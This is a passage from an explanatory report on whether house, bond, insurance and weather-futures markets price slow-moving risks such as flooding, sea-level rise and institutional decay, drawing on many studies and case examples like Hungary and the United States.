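The evidence is weaker for the other two. DellaVigna and Pollet's data end in 2003, four years before they published, and so can't show whether investors learned from the finding. Hong and colleagues found the drought pattern in both halves of their period, 1985–1999 and 2000–2014, but both came before publication.

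Such patterns could fade slowly if Shleifer and Vishny are right. They expect investors to accept an anomaly sooner when its returns are regular and come quickly. Returns from trades based on birth rates or drought trends are noisy and may take years to come.

### Leases that outlast their buyers

*Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2015) found that home buyers in Britain and Singapore value the use of a home more than a century from now, even if investors look only four to eight years ahead. In both countries, some homes are sold as freeholds, which last forever, and others as leaseholds, which typically start at between 99 and 999 years. When a lease ends, the home goes back to the freeholder. The difference in price between a freehold and an otherwise identical home with 100 years left on its lease is therefore what buyers will pay today for the use of the home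 from year 101 onwards.

Giglio and colleagues used sales records from each country, adjusted for differences between the homes, and found that 100-year leaseholds sold for over 10% less than freeholds. If buyers discounted future rents at 5% a year, net of rent growth, rents after year 100 would make up less than 1% of a freehold's price. They estimated that the actual discount rate for such distant benefits was below 2.6%. Leases with more than 700 years left sold for about the same as freeholds, which suggests that the lower price of 100-year leaseholds doesn't come from a dislike of leaseholds as a legal form.

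Both results can hold because the number of years left on a lease is written in the contract, so home buyers don't have to forecast it and can compare homes with different leases. An investor in toy companies has to think of looking up births, then work out what they imply for demand and profits. People can fail to do either, through inattention or poor inference, even if they care a great deal about the distant future.

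Resale also matters. Someone who buys a flat with a long lease may sell it after ten years, but the next buyer can read the contract too and will pay for the remaining years. An investor who spots a neglected risk can't be sure the next buyer will see it, and if that buyer overlooks it, the price may stay wrong for longer than the investor can wait. Climate risk to houses falls between these two cases, because a house may last a century but no contract specifies when the water will arrive.

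## Climate exposure in house, bond and weather-futures prices

To find out whether buyers overpay for a house at risk of flooding, researchers compare how much less the house sells for because of the risk with how much less it should sell for. The second amount depends heavily on the discount rate.

### Working out the right price for one house

Suppose a house would be worth $400,000 if it could never flood. Each year it has a 4% chance of a shallow flood that does $20,000 of damage and a 1% chance of a deep flood that does $120,000. The expected loss is 0.04 × $20,000 + 0.01 × $120,000, or $2,000 a year. A researcher can express thirty years of these losses in today's money by dividing the loss in each year *t* by (1 + r)^t, where *r* is the discount rate, and adding up the results. Suppose similar houses with the same flood risk sell for $380,000, so buyers are taking off $20,000 for the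 risk.

| Discount rate | Present value of losses | Actual price reduction | Overvaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $51,600 | $20,000 | $31,600 |
| 3% | $39,200 | $20,000 | $19,200 |
| 7% | $24,800 | $20,000 | $4,800 |
| 10% | $18,900 | $20,000 | −$1,100 |

For the same house at the same price, the amount buyers take off for climate risk is about half of what it should be if the discount rate is 3%, and slightly too much if the rate is 10%.

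The estimated losses also depend on the thirty-year cut-off. Counting all later years would add $27,500 at a 3% discount rate, but only $3,800 at 7%. Someone who thinks buyers should use a low discount rate therefore also has to estimate how long the house will stand.

### Houses in and around flood zones

The actual price reduction is also hard to measure. Houses near water flood more often but have better views, so a simple comparison may show that risky houses cost more.

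In 2021, Hino and Burke separated the effect of flood risk from the value of a view by following the same houses as FEMA redrew its flood maps. A house keeps its view when a new map moves it into the flood zone, so any change in its price relative to the local market should come from its new status. According to Stanford University's *Stanford researchers reveal that homes in floodplains are overvalued*, rezoned houses lost about 2% of their value, while the cost of fully insuring them would have justified a fall of 4.7% to 10.6%. The almost 4 million single-family homes in flood zones were overvalued by nearly $44 billion in total, or $11,526 each. Commercial buyers, such as companies that rent out houses, discounted flood-zone homes by about five percentage points more than other buyers did.

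Gourevitch, Kousky and colleagues (2023), in *Unpriced Climate Risk and the Potential Consequences of Overvaluation*, included houses outside the official flood zones. They used a flood model to estimate the expected damage to each house between 2020 and 2050 under moderate warming, and compared this with how much less buyers pay because of flood risk. They concluded that US homes are overvalued by a total of $121 billion at a 7% discount rate, $187 billion at 3% and $237 billion at 1%.

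Houses outside the official flood zones account for 69% of the overvaluation. At a 3% discount rate, that leaves about $58 billion inside the zones, which is fairly close to Hino and Burke's figure. The 69% share depends on the assumption that buyers outside the zones take nothing off the price for flood risk. When Gourevitch and colleagues assumed some reduction instead, the total overvaluation fell by 2% to 22%.

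For 55% of the houses at risk, the overvaluation is less than 1% of the price, while 11% of the houses account for 80% of the total overvaluation. Overvaluation in dollars is highest along the coasts, with more than $50 billion in Florida alone, but as a share of house prices it is highest in Appalachia and northern New England. Few properties anywhere are overvalued by at least half, but the share is higher in poor areas, at 0.8% in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods compared with 0.3% in the richest fifth.

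The total could be too high or too low. Gourevitch and colleagues counted underpriced houses as correctly priced, so mistakes about individual houses can inflate the total instead of cancelling out. But they also left out damage to belongings and the cost of cleaning up, and including them would raise the total.

Some states require sellers to tell buyers about flood risk. In counties without such a law, buyers paid about 2.5% less for a house in a flood zone, whether or not local people were worried about climate change. In counties with a law, the discount was 4.5% where people were less worried and 9.7% where they were more worried. Worry seems to affect prices only if buyers also learn which houses are at risk.

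States with disclosure laws may differ in other ways, so it helps to see what happens when a law changes. Pope (2008) studied a North Carolina law that made sellers disclose whether a house was in a flood zone. Before the law, Pope found no sign that these houses sold for less. Afterwards, they sold for about 4% less. The law did not change the risk of flooding, so at least some buyers must previously have been unaware of it or not thought about it. (An experiment that showed flood scores to home buyers comes later, with the corrections.)

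### Two opposite results on rising seas

Rising seas will not reach most of the houses they threaten for decades, whereas a flood can come this year. Bernstein, Gustafson and Lewis (2017), in *Disaster on the Horizon*, studied more than 460,000 sales between 2007 and 2016 of houses within a quarter of a mile of the US coast. They called a house exposed if a six-foot rise in the global sea level would put it under water at the highest tides. They compared exposed and unexposed houses that sold in the same month and postal area and had the same number of bedrooms and a similar elevation and distance from the beach.

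Exposed houses sold for about 7% less. The reduction was larger for houses that would flood sooner.

| Sea-level rise that would flood the house | Price reduction | Years until flooding implied by the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 foot | 14.7% | 78 |
| 2–3 feet | 13.8% | 80 |
| 4–5 feet | 7.8% | 101 |
| 6 feet | 4.4% | 122 |

The last column assumes that the owner loses the whole house when it floods, and uses the low discount rate that Giglio and colleagues inferred from long leases. Bernstein and colleagues found their results compatible with official projections, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from them. With a 5% discount rate, a 4.4% price reduction would imply flooding in about 64 years instead of 122. Someone who accepted both the 5% rate and the later date would conclude that buyers were overreacting.

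Exposed houses might also be cheaper because they are worse in some way that the data don't show. If so, tenants should pay less for them too, but Bernstein and colleagues found no difference in rents. This is good evidence that the lower prices reflect worries about the future.

Investors and people buying second homes discounted exposed homes by about 10%. People buying a home to live in applied almost no discount on average, but where people worried most about climate change, these buyers took off 8.5%. After scientists raised their projections in 2013 and 2014, the discount among investors and second-home buyers grew from 8.7% to 14.8%, but it did not grow among people buying a home to live in.

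Murfin and Spiegel (2020), in *Is the Risk of Sea Level Rise Capitalized in Residential Real Estate?*, found no effect on house prices. Their test relied on the fact that land also rises or sinks. Suppose two houses stand three feet above the highest tides and the sea rises by an eighth of an inch a year. The water will reach the first house in 144 years if its land sinks at the same rate, but will never reach the second if its land rises at that rate. Buyers who take this into account should pay more for extra height where the land is sinking.

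Murfin and Spiegel tested whether height above the sea adds more to house prices where land is sinking, using sales from 23 coastal states between the late 1960s and 2017. Low (2021), in *The Reason Rising Seas Aren't Causing Coastal Property Value Declines*, reproduces an account of the research that contrasts Galveston, Texas, where the land is sinking, with Juneau, Alaska, where it is rising faster than the sea. Height should be worth more in Galveston, but across all the sales it was worth no more where land was sinking. The estimate was precise, so noisy data does not explain the lack of an effect.

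Each design has a weakness that the other avoids. Bernstein and colleagues compared houses in the same area, so they had to rule out hidden differences between low-lying houses and their neighbours. Murfin and Spiegel avoided that problem, but their test works only if buyers know how the land is moving, and Spiegel says land movements get little publicity. Murfin and Spiegel's data also include decades when few buyers had heard of sea-level rise.

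Both results could therefore be right. A buyer might offer less for a house because a map shows that a six-foot rise in sea level would flood it, without knowing that the rise will come sooner in Galveston than in Juneau. This buyer would account for the risk but misjudge its timing.

When buyers become more worried about a risk, the number of sales can fall before prices do. Keys and Mulder (2020), in *Neglected No More*, compared the parts of the Florida coast most exposed to sea-level rise with less exposed parts. Between 2013 and 2018, the number of sales in the most exposed areas fell by 16–20% relative to the others, while prices rose equally fast in both. Relative prices in the exposed areas fell only after 2018, by about 5% by 2020. Keys and Mulder think that buyers became worried first while sellers held out for the old prices, so fewer homes sold.

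Mortgage lenders didn't cause the fall in sales. Cash purchases fell about as much as purchases with a mortgage, and lenders rejected few extra applications. Lenders had little reason to worry, because federal flood insurance protected many of the loans they kept, and federally backed agencies insured more than half of the US mortgage market without charging more in places with higher climate risk.

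Later studies still disagree. Economists at the mortgage agency Freddie Mac found in 2022 that exposed homes in Florida sold for no less than others, according to Financial Advisor's *Coastal Real Estate Can't Seem to Price Climate Risk*. *Sea Level Rise and Home Prices* found that prices of exposed homes on Long Island grew by 0.8 percentage points a year less than those of other homes between 2000 and 2017. If that gap lasted all 17 years, exposed homes would have ended up roughly 12% cheaper relative to the others. *Sea Level Rise and Effects on House Prices* (Phan and Weitzel, 2025) also found lower prices for exposed homes across the United States. Some buyers clearly take rising seas into account, but the discount varies too much between places and buyers for 7% to be a reliable national figure.

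### Bonds from coastal school districts

American school districts borrow by selling bonds. If rising seas drive away residents and lower property values, a district may collect less tax and struggle to repay. *Sea Level Rise and Municipal Bond Yields* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Gustafson and colleagues, 2019) found that investors began to demand more interest from exposed districts after scientists raised their sea-level projections in 2013. The effect was strongest on the East Coast and in states where more people believed in climate change, and it depended mainly on what would happen to a district in the worst-case projections.

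Investors may have taken the risk into account even though the extra interest was small. Suppose rising seas add 0.1 percentage points to a district's yearly chance of default, and a default would cost bondholders 40% of their money. The fair extra interest is 0.001 × 0.4, or 0.04 percentage points, which is $4 a year on a $10,000 bond. A bondholder who gets repaid in twenty years also has no stake in what happens to the town in 2100, whereas a homeowner does, because future buyers will care about it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that investors see little chance of sea-level rise causing defaults in the near future, and those investors could well be right.

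### Insurance bills

A home insurance premium turns the risk of disaster into a yearly bill. Buyers who have never thought about hurricanes still see the premium, and most of them can't get a mortgage without insurance. Insurers can change the premium each year as they learn more about the risk.

Public data on home insurance premiums used to be poor, so Keys and Mulder (2024), in *Property Insurance and Disaster Risk*, inferred more than 74 million premiums from monthly mortgage payments, which often include insurance. The average premium rose from $1,690 in 2017 to $2,750 in 2024, a 28% increase after inflation. Higher building costs explain about 35% of the increase, but insurers also began to charge much more for risk. A home in an area with one standard deviation more disaster risk cost $220 a year more to insure in 2017 and $615 more in 2024.

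Part of the reason was reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own largest losses. Its price roughly doubled between 2018 and 2024. Insurers need more of it where one hurricane or wildfire could damage thousands of the homes they cover. Keys and Mulder therefore compared areas with similar expected losses but different chances of many homes being damaged at once. In the most exposed tenth of postal areas, the rise in reinsurance prices added $425 to the yearly premium.

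In the November 2025 revision of their paper, Keys and Mulder estimate that extra insurance costs left homes in exposed areas worth $43,900 less in 2024 than they would otherwise have been. Prices in these areas still rose, but more slowly. This is the best evidence so far that insurance costs are now affecting house prices.

The fall is surprisingly large. If buyers expect to pay an extra $425 every year forever, a $43,900 fall implies a discount rate of about 1%. At 5%, the same payments would justify a fall of only $8,500. Buyers might expect premiums to keep rising. At a 5% discount rate, an extra cost that starts at $425 and grows by 4% a year is worth $42,500 today. Buyers might also be overreacting, or the estimate might be wrong. Keys and Mulder say that it is noisy and that they can't rule out higher discount rates.

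Keys and Mulder think homeowners treat higher premiums as a sign of worse disasters to come. Among the most exposed areas, they compared those where models project the smallest increases in risk over thirty years with those where models project the largest.

| Projected increase in risk | Extra yearly premium | Fall in house price | Fall per extra dollar of premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | $205 | $26,700 | $130 |
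| Largest third | $515 | $59,200 | $115 |

House prices fell further where models expect risk to grow more. But the fall for each extra dollar of insurance premium was about the same there as elsewhere, so buyers may have been responding only to higher premiums. If so, the price falls reflect forecasts by insurers and reinsurers rather than by buyers.

These results are about wind and fire, not floods, which standard home insurance doesn't cover. Most flood insurance comes from a federal programme that long charged too little. The programme now bases premiums on each property's risk, but it can raise existing customers' premiums by at most 18% a year. A household that pays a third of the right premium would reach it only after seven yearly increases.

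State regulators can also make premiums a weaker signal of the risk from other disasters. Keys and Mulder found that in the states that restrict premiums most, insurers passed on very little of the increase in reinsurance costs. Insurers can drop customers instead. Nationwide, the rise in reinsurance prices led them to refuse about 30% more renewals in the most exposed counties. As with house sales in Florida, a researcher who looked only at prices would miss part of the response.

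### Temperature futures

The weather-futures market seems to have kept up with slow change in the climate. These contracts pay out according to the temperature in a particular month. Energy companies, for example, use them to hedge against mild winters, and other traders use them to bet on the weather.

A summer contract is based on cooling degree days. The exchange takes the number of degrees by which each day's average temperature at a city's airport exceeds 65°F, and adds these up over the month. A day that averages 85°F adds 20 degree days. Each degree day is worth $20, so a trader who buys a July contract at 300 degree days makes $600 if the total is 330.

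Schlenker and Taylor (2019), in *Market Expectations of a Warming Climate*, collected weather-futures prices for eight US cities between 2001 and 2020. They used prices from about four weeks before each month began, when nobody could forecast that month's weather, so the price should reflect what traders considered normal. The price of a summer month's contract rose by about 2.4 degree days a year, about the same rate as climate models had projected. Temperatures at the cities' airports rose by about 3 degree days a year, but the difference was within the margin of error.

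Traders can match the warming trend using only past temperatures, so matching it is limited evidence of foresight. Suppose July warms by 3 degree days every year, and traders expect each July to match the average of the last ten. Their forecasts will also rise by 3 degree days a year, but will always be 16.5 degree days too low, an error worth $330 a contract.

Schlenker and Taylor have better evidence that traders looked ahead. The warming implied by prices differed between cities and months, and these differences matched the climate models more closely than they matched past temperatures at the airports. Traders also came to expect colder Februaries in the north-east, a trend that newer research on Arctic air had suggested but that neither the older climate models nor the local temperature records showed. Schlenker and Taylor think that traders were following the science, though this rests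 on one month in four cities.

The weather-futures market has several advantages over the housing market. Traders who bet against the warming trend can lose money within weeks, and those who spot a pricing mistake can profit just as quickly. The arbitrage problem that Shleifer and Vishny described, where clients withdraw their money before the trader turns out to be right, therefore hardly arises. Every contract is settled by measured temperatures, so the result isn't open to dispute. The discount rate makes almost no difference over a few weeks, and futures prices don't reflect amenities such as sea views, as house prices do.

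The weather-futures market is small, and trading fell after 2008. On many days no one traded, so the recorded price was the previous one. Schlenker and Taylor got similar results after leaving out contracts whose prices had not changed during the week they studied, which removed about half the data.

Short contracts help traders learn, but they also limit what their prices can show. BloombergQuint's *Markets Don't Buy Republican Skepticism on Climate Change* points out that investors might recognize warming as it happens but doubt the more extreme long-term projections. A trader can do well every year for twenty years without forming a view about 2050, but someone buying a beach house needs one.

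### Four reasons for the same price

Buyers took $20,000 off the price of the $400,000 house for flood risk, but the flood model and a 3% discount rate implied a reduction of $39,200. Each later buyer would also take off about $20,000.

| Buyer | Expected flood damage | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the full risk | $1,020 a year | 3% |
| Doubts the flood model | $2,000 a year if the model is right, which they consider 51% likely, and nothing if it is wrong | 3% |
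| Expects public help | $2,000 a year, of which the government will pay 49% | 3% |
| Cares less about the future | $2,000 a year | 9.3% |

Buyers who are unaware of the risk underweight it, and so do buyers who doubt the model, if the model is right. Buyers who expect public help may be correctly predicting what the government will do. Researchers who have only the price cannot distinguish any of these buyers from those with a high discount rate.

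Researchers can learn more when only one of these things changes. The North Carolina law changed what buyers knew, so ignorance or inattention must explain part of the gap there. Fang and colleagues (2023) found something similar in Miami after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012. Before the storm, homes in Miami's riskiest areas sold for about 4% more than others, perhaps because of their views. Afterwards they sold for less, although the storm had not made Miami more likely to flood.

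Disbelief probably matters too. In Bakkensen and Barrage's door-to-door survey in Rhode Island, nearly 40% of flood-zone residents said they were "not at all" worried about flooding over the next ten years. But some may be unworried because they have insurance or expect compensation.

High discount rates are a less convincing general explanation. Buyers of long leases pay for the use of a home a century from now, and Bernstein and colleagues found lower prices even for houses not expected to flood for almost a century. Flood-zone buyers could be unusually impatient, but there is no obvious reason to expect that.

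The effect of expected public help is the hardest to measure. Liao, one of Gourevitch's co-authors, told Resources for the Future that buyers may count on disaster aid or new flood defences, and that lenders bear part of the risk on a mortgaged house. Spiegel thinks buyers may reasonably expect sea walls, and points out that Boston and New York are already planning storm barriers. Duke University's *Why Coastal Property Values Grow Despite Climate Risks* describes a model in which coastal prices eventually fall if the federal government stops subsidizing coastal protection or ends tax breaks for wealthy owners. Researchers could measure how much of the gap comes from expected help only if the government changed how much help it credibly promised without also changing what buyers know about the risk.

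## Government debt and the slow decay of political institutions

A government bond is in some ways easier to value than a house by the sea, because it promises fixed payments on fixed dates. If the bond is in dollars or euros, the main risk is that the government won't pay. If weaker courts and parliaments make a government more likely to default years later, bond investors have a strong reason to notice early.

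### What a spread and a rating measure

In June 2017, Argentina sold a 100-year bond. The country had defaulted five times in the previous century, yet investors placed orders for $9.75 billion when $2.75 billion was on sale, according to Ballard-Rosa, Mosley and Wellhausen (2019), in *Contingent Advantage*. The bond paid an effective 8% a year. Long-dated US government bonds, which investors consider safe, paid about 3%, so Argentina's spread was about five percentage points.

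As with the coastal school districts' bonds, the fair spread is roughly the yearly chance of default times the share of the money lost. If buyers expected to lose 60% of their money in a default, a five-point spread would cover a yearly default chance of about 8%. That is more than the historical rate of five defaults in a century, or 5% a year, so the buyers were not ignoring the risk. Some of the spread may have been a reward for bearing risk, in which case they thought the yearly chance of default was below 8%. Argentina's default three years later doesn't show that the price was wrong, because a yearly chance of 8% adds up to about 22% over three years.

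A credit rating is a letter grade for the same risk. The three main agencies are S&P, Moody's and Fitch, and most governments pay them for a rating. Grades from AAA down to BBB− (Baa3 at Moody's) count as investment grade, and anything lower is "junk", which many funds are not allowed to buy. Agencies also publish an outlook, which indicates whether the next change is more likely to be an upgrade or a downgrade.

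### How weaker courts could lead to missed payments

*Clientelism, Institutions, and Sovereign Default* (Azzimonti and Mitra, 2026), a Richmond Fed working paper, offers one explanation of how institutional decay leads to default. It focuses on "horizontal accountability", or how far courts, legislatures and independent oversight bodies can restrain the executive. Where it is weak, a government can borrow money to reward its supporters.

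In their model, a leader needs the backing of *m* regions out of *n*, and those *m* regions share the rewards. Suppose the country has ten regions and the leader has $10 million to hand out. If all ten must agree, each gets $1 million on average. If only two must agree, each gets $5 million on average, while all ten still share the cost of repaying the debt. The fewer regions the leader needs, the more attractive it is to borrow to fund these rewards, and the more likely the country is to default in a downturn.

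Weak auditing can also conceal debts. Kalyanpur's *Does Democracy Pay?* describes a study in which Horn and colleagues compared successive editions of the World Bank's debt statistics for 146 countries over five decades. Governments had under-reported their debt by about 1% of GDP on average. The hidden debt built up in good years and was discovered in bad ones. Cormier (2022) found that openness about public debt predicts developing countries' creditworthiness more consistently than measures of democracy do, so auditing may matter more to creditors than elections.

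The effects can take years to appear. Azzimonti and Mitra describe how accountability in India began to weaken around 2010, but one kind of discretionary grant to the states became much more uneven only in 2014–2016. The rules for these grants change every five years, so a less restrained government could not redirect them immediately.

Investors should react to institutional decay right away, even if it raises the risk of default only years later. Suppose a government weakens its audit office this year. The yearly chance of default stays at 0.5% for five years and then rises to 3%, and a default would cost bondholders 60% of their money. The fair spread on a two-year bond stays at 0.3 percentage points. But the fair spread on a ten-year bond rises immediately from 0.3 points to about 1 point, because the bond will still be outstanding when the default risk rises. If the ten-year spread stays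 at 0.3 points until year five, investors have reacted late.

### Accountability and spreads in 51 countries

Azzimonti and Mitra tested the link between accountability and spreads using data from 1994 to 2023 on 25 emerging economies and 26 developed countries. They took accountability scores from V-Dem, a research project that asks thousands of experts to rate countries' institutions. They compared each country with itself in other years and adjusted for worldwide events, economic growth, earlier debt and defaults.

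In emerging economies, stronger accountability went with lower spreads, but the relationship was curved. If *A* is the accountability score, the part of the spread linked to it is −2.20*A* + 1.32*A*², in percentage points. The average score in these countries was 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The table uses the formula to calculate how the spread changes as a country's score falls by 0.8 three times in a row.

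| Fall in accountability score | Change in spread |
|---|---|
| From 1.31 to 0.51 | −0.2 points |
| From 0.51 to −0.29 | +1.5 points |
| From −0.29 to −1.09 | +3.2 points |

The formula is only an approximation, and the small fall in the top row probably means nothing. But in an emerging economy with fairly strong institutions, the spread hardly changes in the early stages of decay, while the same amount of decay later goes with a large increase. Spreads would therefore give little warning of slow decay while the damage was still small.

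In developed countries, Azzimonti and Mitra found no significant relationship between accountability and spreads. But accountability varied much less in these countries, with a standard deviation of 0.32, and the estimates were imprecise, so the result doesn't show that investors there ignore institutions. Azzimonti and Mitra also describe their results for emerging economies as a correlation, since an economic crisis could both raise spreads and weaken institutions.

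An earlier study, *The Value of Institutions for Financial Markets*, also found that democracy and accountability generally go with lower spreads in emerging markets, after allowing for their effects on the economy. So investors in these countries seem to react to institutions.

### Whether the reaction is late or too small

Azzimonti and Mitra also traced what happened after accountability improved in emerging economies. Spreads fell mostly within the first two years, while the use of public money to buy support kept falling for all five years they followed. If investors had waited for the benefits to appear in government spending, spreads should have kept falling too. This is some evidence against a long delay between the year V-Dem's score changed and the market's response, but investors might have been able to see the change coming earlier.

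It is harder to tell whether the reaction was large enough, because that requires knowing the right spread. Azzimonti and Mitra's model can't provide it. They assume that lenders break even on average, and they chose the model's settings to reproduce features of real debt markets, so the model treats market prices as roughly correct even if they are not.

Yoo studied credit ratings instead. According to Kalyanpur, Yoo compared countries where democracy was eroding with otherwise similar countries where it was not, and found that erosion was associated with rating downgrades. This method, called matching, makes it less likely that a weak economy explains the result, but the agencies may still have downgraded these countries too late or by too little.

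Measuring the delay is difficult because researchers date the start of democratic erosion with hindsight. Yoo took the episodes from a V-Dem dataset that identifies a decline only once it is large enough, then backdates it to the year it began. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists Cambodia as a newly identified case of a decline that began after 2015. Each year's change was marginal, and the changes took a decade to add up. An agency that had downgraded Cambodia in 2020 would look five years late in the dataset, even though it acted well before V-Dem identified the decline. Anyone checking forecasts of backsliding under rapid AI progress could face a similar wait. News-based models, discussed later with the corrections, try to detect erosion earlier.

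Changes in spreads and ratings can't show on their own whether investors underreact to institutional decay. A better test would look at investors' later returns, as the studies of gradual news about companies did. If investors do underreact, bonds from countries with decaying institutions should later do worse than other bonds that had the same spread.

### Investors pay less attention when money is cheap

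Ballard-Rosa and colleagues found that how much investors care about a government's politics depends on what else they can buy. They collected data on about 245,000 bond issues by 131 governments between 1990 and 2016, and tested whether more democratic governments were more likely to sell new bonds in a given month. Their main estimates leave out the rich countries of the OECD. They compared each country with itself over time and used changes in US interest rates within each year.

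When ten-year US government bonds paid about 7%, a government whose democracy score was one standard deviation higher was 24 percentage points more likely to sell bonds in a given month. A more cautious estimate, based on how much democracy typically changed within a country, was 13 points. When US bonds paid about 5% or less, democracy made no clear difference. The same pattern held for judicial independence and for the legislature's power over the executive.

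Their explanation is that investors who can earn 7% safely are choosy about where else they lend. When safe bonds pay little, investors accept more political risk in search of higher returns.

This could be a form of underweighting. Someone who buys a ten-year bond when interest rates are low may still own it when rates have risen and the government struggles to borrow again, so an investor who looked ten years ahead would care about the country's courts even in good times. Suppose a government sells bonds easily in 2020 and has to replace them in 2030, when US bonds pay 7%. Its weak institutions would then matter a great deal, but conditions on the day of the sale would have given the original buyers little reason to think about them.

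But Ballard-Rosa and colleagues measured whether governments sold bonds and how much they raised, not the interest they paid, so investors may have lent to countries with weak courts and charged enough interest to cover the risk. Low interest rates also make default less likely for a while, because governments can easily borrow to repay old debts. Ahuja, Mosley and Rosendorff (2026), in *The Other China Shock*, suggest another explanation, that Chinese lending helped less democratic governments sell bonds. If so, private investors may have been counting on Chinese support rather than neglecting politics.

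### Do ratings lead or follow the market?

Credit ratings tend to follow changes in a government's risk, although rating agencies' analysts study each country for years and could in theory notice slow decay before traders do. Ballard-Rosa and colleagues say that agencies respond to risk rather than anticipate it. Bond prices change every day, but in their data ratings changed in only 2% of monthly observations.

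Some of this delay may be deliberate, since a rating that changed with every market scare would be little use to a pension fund. But agencies also have a commercial reason to wait. In *First-mover disadvantage*, Klusak, Kraemer and Vu studied 102 governments between 2000 and 2019 and found that S&P tended to lose business when it downgraded first. Each step down raised the probability of losing the rating contract by 2.4%. When institutions decay gradually, no single event forces an agency to act, so it can easily put off the decision.

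Ratings are therefore a poor measure of when investors first noticed a problem. Yoo's study finds downgrades after democratic erosion, but bond investors may have reacted before the downgrades.

### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Hungary's courts lost their independence early in Orbán's rule, so the damage had plenty of time to affect the country's bonds. Hungary fell by 0.451 between 2009 and 2025 on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, which runs from 0 to 1. Nord and colleagues report that this was the largest fall among countries whose current decline followed a period of stability. V-Dem classed Hungary as a liberal democracy when Orbán took office. From 2018, it classed the country as an electoral autocracy, a regime that holds multiparty elections but is not democratic.

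Hungary's credit ratings recovered while its institutions continued to weaken. All three agencies cut the country to junk between November 2011 and January 2012, when it was short of money and the eurozone was in crisis, and all three restored it to investment grade in 2016. The yield on its ten-year bonds in forints, the local currency, fell from about 10% in January 2012 to a little over 3% at the end of 2016. German yields fell by only about two percentage points, so Hungary's spread over Germany narrowed by roughly five points. Much of the improvement reflected lower inflation and a calmer eurozone. If investors demanded any extra yield for the loss of judicial independence, the economic recovery outweighed it.

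In ProMarket, the political scientists Johnston and Johnson describe how Hungarian investors lost interest in forint bonds in 2021–22, a decade after the changes to the courts, as inflation and the government's borrowing needs rose. Higher yields did not bring them back. Orbán's government had to drop some of its election spending promises, borrow abroad again and offer bonds that protected savers against inflation. Hungary stayed investment grade throughout, and foreign investors continued to buy its foreign-currency bonds fairly readily.

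Inflation was the immediate cause of the crisis, so the crisis isn't evidence that investors had finally noticed the decay of the courts. But that decay made the crisis harder to manage, because the European Union was threatening to withhold funds over the rule of law. The government agreed to reforms to try to secure the money. An investor in 2012 might have foreseen that weakening the courts would eventually put EU funds at risk, but would have struggled to predict when or how much money.

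From 2023, as inflation eased, the Hungarian government adopted policies intended to force banks and households to buy its bonds. These policies helped it borrow on terms that savers would not have freely accepted. They also made forint yields a poorer measure of investors' confidence in the government, because yields may be low when people are compelled to lend.

After Orbán lost the April 2026 election, the rating agencies took about seven months to respond. Moody's changed its outlook from negative to stable on 20 November, citing institutional reforms and better relations with the EU, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Moody's Revises Hungary's Rating Outlook to Stable, Affirms Baa2* (2026). S&P followed a week later and Fitch on 4 December. Xinhua's *Fitch revises Hungary's sovereign rating outlook from negative to stable* (2026) cites the new government's reforms and renewed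 access to EU money as reasons for Fitch's decision.

None of the three agencies raised the rating itself. Fitch left Hungary at BBB, two steps above junk. It expected a budget deficit of 7.1% of GDP in 2026 and still counted the earlier deterioration in governance against the country. So agencies do take institutions into account, but they have to weigh the lower risk from better institutions against the debts the old government left.

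Hungary never defaulted during these sixteen years, so an investor who bought its dollar bonds and ignored what was happening to its courts would have received every payment. But sixteen years without a default are only weak evidence that the risk was low, just as a house can stay dry for ten years despite a serious risk of flooding.

### Turkey and the United States

Turkey's ratings, by contrast, improved without any democratic recovery. Nord and colleagues describe the country as a stable autocracy whose democratic decline is finished. All three agencies nevertheless raised its rating in 2024, after its central bank returned to fighting inflation with high interest rates. In Hungary, institutions and prospects of repayment improved together, so it is hard to tell which mattered to the agencies. Turkey's upgrades suggest that better economic policy can be enough to raise a country's rating.

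The recent decline in the United States has been much faster. The country's score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and Nord and colleagues report that the legislature's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025 alone. They found elections largely unaffected, though their 2025 election scores are based on the 2024 vote.

During this period, the bond market reacted most clearly to trade policy. Yields on US government bonds jumped in April 2025 after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and Trump soon paused most of them. Johnston and Johnson see this as a case of bond investors restraining a government. But the investors were responding to a sudden announcement with obvious economic effects, so the episode is weak evidence of how they judge a gradual weakening of Congress.

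Ratings have moved only slightly. In May 2025, Moody's became the last of the three major agencies to remove the United States' top rating, citing growing debt and interest costs. Fitch mentioned worsening governance when it downgraded the country in 2023, but it was referring mainly to repeated fights over the debt limit, and the downgrade came before most of the decline that V-Dem recorded.

US bonds are also a poor test because they are the benchmark for other countries' spreads. If investors became more worried about the United States, Argentina's spread over US bonds could shrink without Argentina becoming any safer. Mosley (2023) also notes in *The Financial and Economic Dangers of Democratic Backsliding* that investors find it hard to flee to safety when the political risk is American. They normally flee to US bonds, so yields could stay low even if many investors had noticed the decline,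 because they had nowhere better to put so much money.

### What creditors lose and what citizens lose

Investors might be right to charge little for institutional decay, because it need not lead to default. Azzimonti and Mitra used their model to simulate an autocracy whose ruler faces the weakest possible constraints and never loses power. Defaults disappeared and spreads fell to almost zero. The ruler paid supporters more than twice as much as in the model's typical emerging economy, but funded the payments mainly through taxes. A ruler who expects to stay in power has a reason to avoid default, because he also expects to suffer its consequences.

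This case is extreme, since real autocrats do lose power, but it shows that a perfectly accurate spread can be close to zero in a country where citizens have no protection from their government.

Institutional decay can cost citizens far more than it costs creditors. Suppose a country has a GDP of $200 billion and owes $100 billion. Weakened courts raise the yearly chance of default by 0.1 percentage points, and a default would cost creditors half their money. Creditors' expected loss rises by $50 million a year, which justifies raising the spread on the country's debt by only 0.05 percentage points. If the same weak courts allow officials to waste 1% of GDP on overpriced contracts, citizens lose $2 billion a year, forty times the creditors' expected loss. The spread also leaves out the harm to people who are unfairly jailed or silenced, unless their treatment affects repayment.

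Creditors' interests can even conflict with other people's. Wellhausen studied 237 disputes in which foreign companies took governments to arbitration between 1995 and 2011. According to Kalyanpur, bondholders objected to a seizure of company property when it hurt the government's finances, but not when it raised money that could help repay them. But Biglaiser, Lee and Yoo (2025), in *Foreign asset expropriation and sovereign bond ratings in the developing world*, found that rating agencies treat such seizures as a sign that a government is less likely to repay. One group may be wrong about repayment, or the agencies may be looking further ahead.

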